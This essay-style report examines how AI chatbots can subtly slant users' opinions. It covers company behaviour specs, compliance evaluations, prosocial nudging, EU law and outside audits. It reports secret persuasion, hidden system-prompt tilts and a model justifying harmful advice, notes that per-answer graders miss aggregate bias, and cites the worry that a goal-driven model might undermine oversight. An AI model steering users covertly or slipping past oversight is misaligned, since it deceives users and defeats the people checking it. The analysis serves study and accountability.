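The simplest rule is that a system may say only what is true and not misleading. Under this rule, the chatbot could not invent a study on air pollution. It also could not report that shops in another city lost a fifth of their trade after a closure but leave out that they recovered within a year. Fact-checkers can test for falsehoods by looking up the claims in a random sample of answers. Misleading answers are harder to find, but researchers could ask readers what they believe about the shops after reading an answer and compare that with what happened.

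Accidental selection of what to mention can pass both checks, and Xu and colleagues used search summaries to show that selection alone can shift attitudes. If the chatbot mentions cleaner air in nine answers out of ten but disabled drivers in only four, the residents as a group hear more about one side, even though each answer may be accurate and fair enough.

A stricter rule allows influence only through reasons that people can check. It forbids flattery, false urgency and vague claims that "experts agree". Auditors could give ordinary users ten minutes with each answer and count how many of its reasons they verify. They could also show some users the full answer and others the same conclusion without the reasons. If both groups change their views equally, the reasons aren't persuading people. ChatGPT's moral advice, for example, influenced people whether or not an argument came with it.

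This rule doesn't cover influence that doesn't depend on reasons, such as slanted autocomplete, which may draw writers' attention to certain subjects. Someone who reads three checkable arguments for the closure and one against it may be influenced in the same way, especially if they check none of them.

### Aims, labels and settings

A ban on hidden aims would stop the chatbot from favouring the closure because a bicycle-hire company pays the chatbot's owner. Auditors could inspect the system prompt and the training objective for such aims. They could also tell one copy of the chatbot that a bicycle company sponsors it and another that a car park operator does, then compare their answers. The secret persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment would clearly break the ban.

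A rule that depends on a system's aims would not cover a slant with no aim behind it, like the one in Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiment. Asking a model about its aims may not help either, since the model in Williams and colleagues' study justified even harmful advice as good for the user.

Another rule would make companies disclose any lean in their chatbot's answers, for instance that they favour the closure by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Outsiders could check the disclosure by measuring the lean themselves. But a company can disclose only a lean it has looked for, and a disclosure based on one task may be wrong for another, as Tsirtsis and colleagues' results on atheism showed. Even an accurate disclosure may not protect users any better than the warnings about slanted autocomplete did.

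Finally, the company could make it a rule to let users choose or change the lean, rather than impose one on everyone. Testers can switch the setting and see whether the answers change as promised. The rule doesn't address the effect of the default. If 5% of the residents change the setting, the other 95,000 still get the default lean. Residents the chatbot has already persuaded may also prefer the setting that agrees with their new opinion.

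The rules on truth, reasons and aims each apply to a single answer or a purpose, so a system can follow all of them and still show a slight bias across thousands of accurate answers. A company can detect such a bias only by measuring many answers together. The disclosure rule could require this, but only if it obliges companies to look for biases as well as report the ones they know about.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

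OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and has updated it at least twice since. The *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers and about false premises in users' questions, among others, but none to the rules on agendas or manipulation. Those rules have probably changed little, although the updates also included small edits that the notes don't describe. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), applies to the company's general-access models but not fully to some specialised ones.

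| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Never steer users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda | Don't manipulate people in ethically or epistemically problematic ways |
| Contested opinions | By default, give context on moral questions without taking a stance | Give balanced information and generally don't volunteer opinions on divisive political questions |
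| Independence of mind | Support users' explorations without trying to influence their conclusions | Avoid fostering problematic complacency and dependence |

OpenAI's idea of steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints over others, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI includes refusals because it regards them as implicitly endorsing the status quo. But it bans such conduct only when the assistant has an agenda or is attempting to influence the user. Likewise, the rule against lying covers omissions only if they are deliberate. An assistant that accidentally left disabled drivers out of its answers would break neither rule.

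Anthropic tells Claude to treat it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't feel comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. This test suits secret commissions and calculated flattery, but it is little use against a bias that the model doesn't know about, because the model would have no reason to feel uncomfortable. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be complicated, and it asks Claude to draw on its understanding of human ethics to find it.

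The documents also differ in how firm their rules are. OpenAI writes that the assistant must "never" pursue its own agenda. Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help build weapons capable of mass casualties, but ordinary manipulation of users is not on it. Claude is supposed to use judgment in those cases. That allows for hard cases, such as a therapist's exercise that works only if the client doesn't know its purpose, but it makes violations harder for an outsider to prove.

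OpenAI's rule on contested opinions has exceptions. The assistant should state that genocide and slavery are wrong, and it should argue one side if a user asks it to. It may try to change the mind of someone who writes that taxes are bad. But it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir up young British adults against their government. These refusals target tailored political persuasion, so they don't cover a default lean that reaches a billion people without tailoring.

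Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also replace the neutral default. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant tells a user that it opposes the policy. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Keeping the instruction hidden would break a rule requiring companies to disclose a lean. OpenAI's usage policies do forbid some kinds of deliberate deception.

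OpenAI makes a stronger promise about ChatGPT itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it will never use its own standing instructions in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". Because this covers only intentional compromises, a company could keep a similar promise and still write an instruction like X's to Grok, which produced a pro-life tilt without mentioning abortion.

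### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports the company's own test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

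| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI has since released newer models. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o is expected, because the company trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. The totals also combine rules about steering with rules about other things, such as whether a bot told to answer only in haiku sticks to one haiku. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight rules by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

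On average, each requirement gets fewer than three conversations. That is enough to reveal a model that openly lectures its users, but not one that favours the car-free centre slightly too often. The test would miss this bias even with more conversations, because the grader judges each reply separately. OpenAI makes the best-scoring model in the table, which is also the grader.

Outsiders can run similar tests. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated audit that extracts rules from developers' published documents, writes prompts to test them, and uses models to judge the replies. It mainly tests whether a developer's rules are consistent with its model's behaviour and with the verdicts of a judge model from the same developer. A company can't easily dismiss a failure on this test, because its own model judged that the reply broke the rules. A pass is less informative, because the judge may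 share the other model's bias and fail to detect it.

### The dispute over good influence

A system could follow all these rules and still try to make its users better people. The philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether it should in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, where he described a range of possible systems. At one end is a system as obedient as a hammer, which its owner can use to drive a nail or to hit someone. At the other is a system with goals entirely its own, which helps people only if it is paid or happens to want to.

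Current chatbots already differ somewhat from a tool like a hammer, because they refuse certain requests and push back on others, such as a request for help hiding an affair. MacAskill would go further and give chatbots prosocial drives, so that they help users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for other people. These chatbots might also have a broad, uncontroversial idea of what a good outcome is, but they would not promote a particular moral view.

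Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a letter telling his brother that he won't share their late mother's house. An obedient chatbot would write it. The kind of chatbot MacAskill favours might write it and also ask whether the man wants to stay on speaking terms with his brother. A chatbot that promoted one moral view, such as a strict duty to family, would try to talk him into sharing the house.

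MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, often without strong views about the result. The system's character, which a handful of companies currently decide, would then settle many questions that users leave open. MacAskill sees room for nudges that users would welcome on reflection, and for nudges that clearly benefit society with little disadvantage to the user. The first kind is based on the user's own values, although it is often unclear what someone would conclude on reflection. The second kind is harder to defend to the user because it puts other people's interests ahead of what the user asked for.

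Wiblin objected that the idea gives many people "the creeps". They may not mind nudges from a system whose values they share, but they would wonder how it was subtly changing its answers to push them around if it had been programmed by people with very different philosophical commitments. This objection is much stronger against hidden nudges than against open ones. The man can ignore a question about his brother, but he may not notice if the chatbot softens his letter without telling him.

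OpenAI favors stricter restraint. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It argues that if its models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Even so, the Model Spec allows a mild version of what MacAskill wants. The assistant should assume, unless evidence suggests otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. Users' instructions override this assumption, so OpenAI and MacAskill differ mainly over what the assistant should do when a user wants something less kind.

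Some people prefer restraint because they worry about losing control of AI systems, not about users' opinions. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports the view that OpenAI's approach is safer because a model with long-term goals may conclude that it has to undermine human oversight for the greater good. This worry still counts against strong prosocial drives, because a system that cares a great deal about how people turn out has more reason to get around their objections.

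The opposite complaint is that MacAskill's proposal is too cautious. That complaint would rest on perfectionism, the view that institutions may promote good ways of living instead of staying neutral between them. Joseph Raz defended this view for governments. A chatbot limited to uncontroversial values could have said little against slavery in a society where nearly everyone with power accepted it. OpenAI already has its assistant condemn slavery, so the company evidently thinks some moral views are sound enough to state. A perfectionist could ask OpenAI to have the assistant condemn cruelty to farm animals too.

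Hardly anyone now disputes that slavery is wrong, but people do disagree about farming. Promoting sound values would make the most difference on questions where people disagree, but on those questions a company's mistake would reach everyone who uses its chatbot. MacAskill also warns that locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

Even a short list of mild values may be controversial. An article in Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's constitution, such as privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, as distinctly Western. For example, if a family's elders normally decide about property, a chatbot that tells a man in that family "it's your decision" favors individual choice over the elders' authority.

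MacAskill's middle path is therefore easiest to defend when the user can see the nudge and turn it off. An open question about the brother meets that condition, but even a kind change to the letter doesn't if it is made silently.

### What EU law covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and its ban on manipulative systems has applied since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

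The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company might break the ban without intending to distort anything. But the system must still use a subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative technique. A slightly slanted summary of the car-free centre probably doesn't, and the harm to any one reader would be small. A lawyer could argue that the effects on many readers might add up, since the ban also protects groups, but the summary would still have to use a banned technique.

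Tsirtsis and colleagues examine other parts of EU law and conclude that tilting users' text, "while problematic, is still legal". Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. It is unclear whether developers also have to test for tilts or tell anyone about them. The Act imposes much stricter duties on systems intended to influence elections or voting, which it classes as high-risk. A writing tool isn't intended to do that, so this category doesn't cover it even if it does influence votes.

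Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues think a tilt is unlikely to qualify, because the Act's examples are of harms such as illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads widely. The Act could be read more widely, because its introductory text also mentions harmful bias that poses risks to societies and threats to democratic values. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but describes it as strategic, which again does not fit an accidental tilt well.

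The Act's labelling rules don't help much either. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this requirement will rarely apply to platforms. A label also wouldn't show readers which views the text favoured.

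The Digital Services Act seems the more promising law. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The risks include negative effects on freedom of expression, civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that slanted text could have such effects but doubt that judges would count it as a systemic risk until research establishes the causal link.

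There is a good argument against waiting for that research, because the law requires platforms to look for foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, including those that arise from the design of their algorithms, intended or not. On this reading, X or LinkedIn would have to investigate whether an AI writing feature shifts opinion before anyone had proved that it does. However, the EU wrote these rules for platforms and search engines, and a stand-alone chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category.

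Enforcement is also a problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support independent data access for researchers. In 2025, the EU fined X €120 million for the first confirmed breach of the Digital Services Act. The fine shows that the EU can punish a large platform, but proving that a writing tool tilts public opinion would be much harder.

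### Audits, public instructions and a variety of models

Outside audits are the most direct way to find an accidental lean, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. The Grok audit needed only 78 posts and model access that any developer can buy. Auditors should test each task separately and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. Measuring how the answers affect people is harder and usually requires the company's cooperation.

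Publishing the system prompt lets auditors find the cause of a lean as well as its size, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok. Publication alone would have achieved little in that case, because the sentence that caused most of the lean looks harmless. Published instructions also don't show leans that come from training, and a company can rewrite them overnight. A dated public record of every change would at least let auditors connect a new lean to a new instruction.

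A variety of models helps only if their leans differ. Suppose two otherwise identical AIs have neutral points of 0.7 and 0.3 in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of opinion, so they pull posts towards those values. If equally influential users split evenly between them, the average pull is towards 0.5. If 80% choose the first, it is towards 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Variety among products that few people use does little to offset a dominant one.

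Real models seem to vary less than that, since models from different companies had largely similar biases in Tsirtsis and colleagues' tests. If both models had a neutral point of 0.7, the average pull would be towards 0.7 however people divided themselves between the two. Models with opposite leans could drive their two groups of users apart, because people tend to pick the model that already agrees with them.

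Regulators who want a variety of models to protect the public would therefore need audits to find out whether the available models differ, and in which direction. A city council choosing a chatbot to answer residents' questions about the car-free centre could also ask for audit results on local transport before signing the contract, and repeat the audit a month before the vote.
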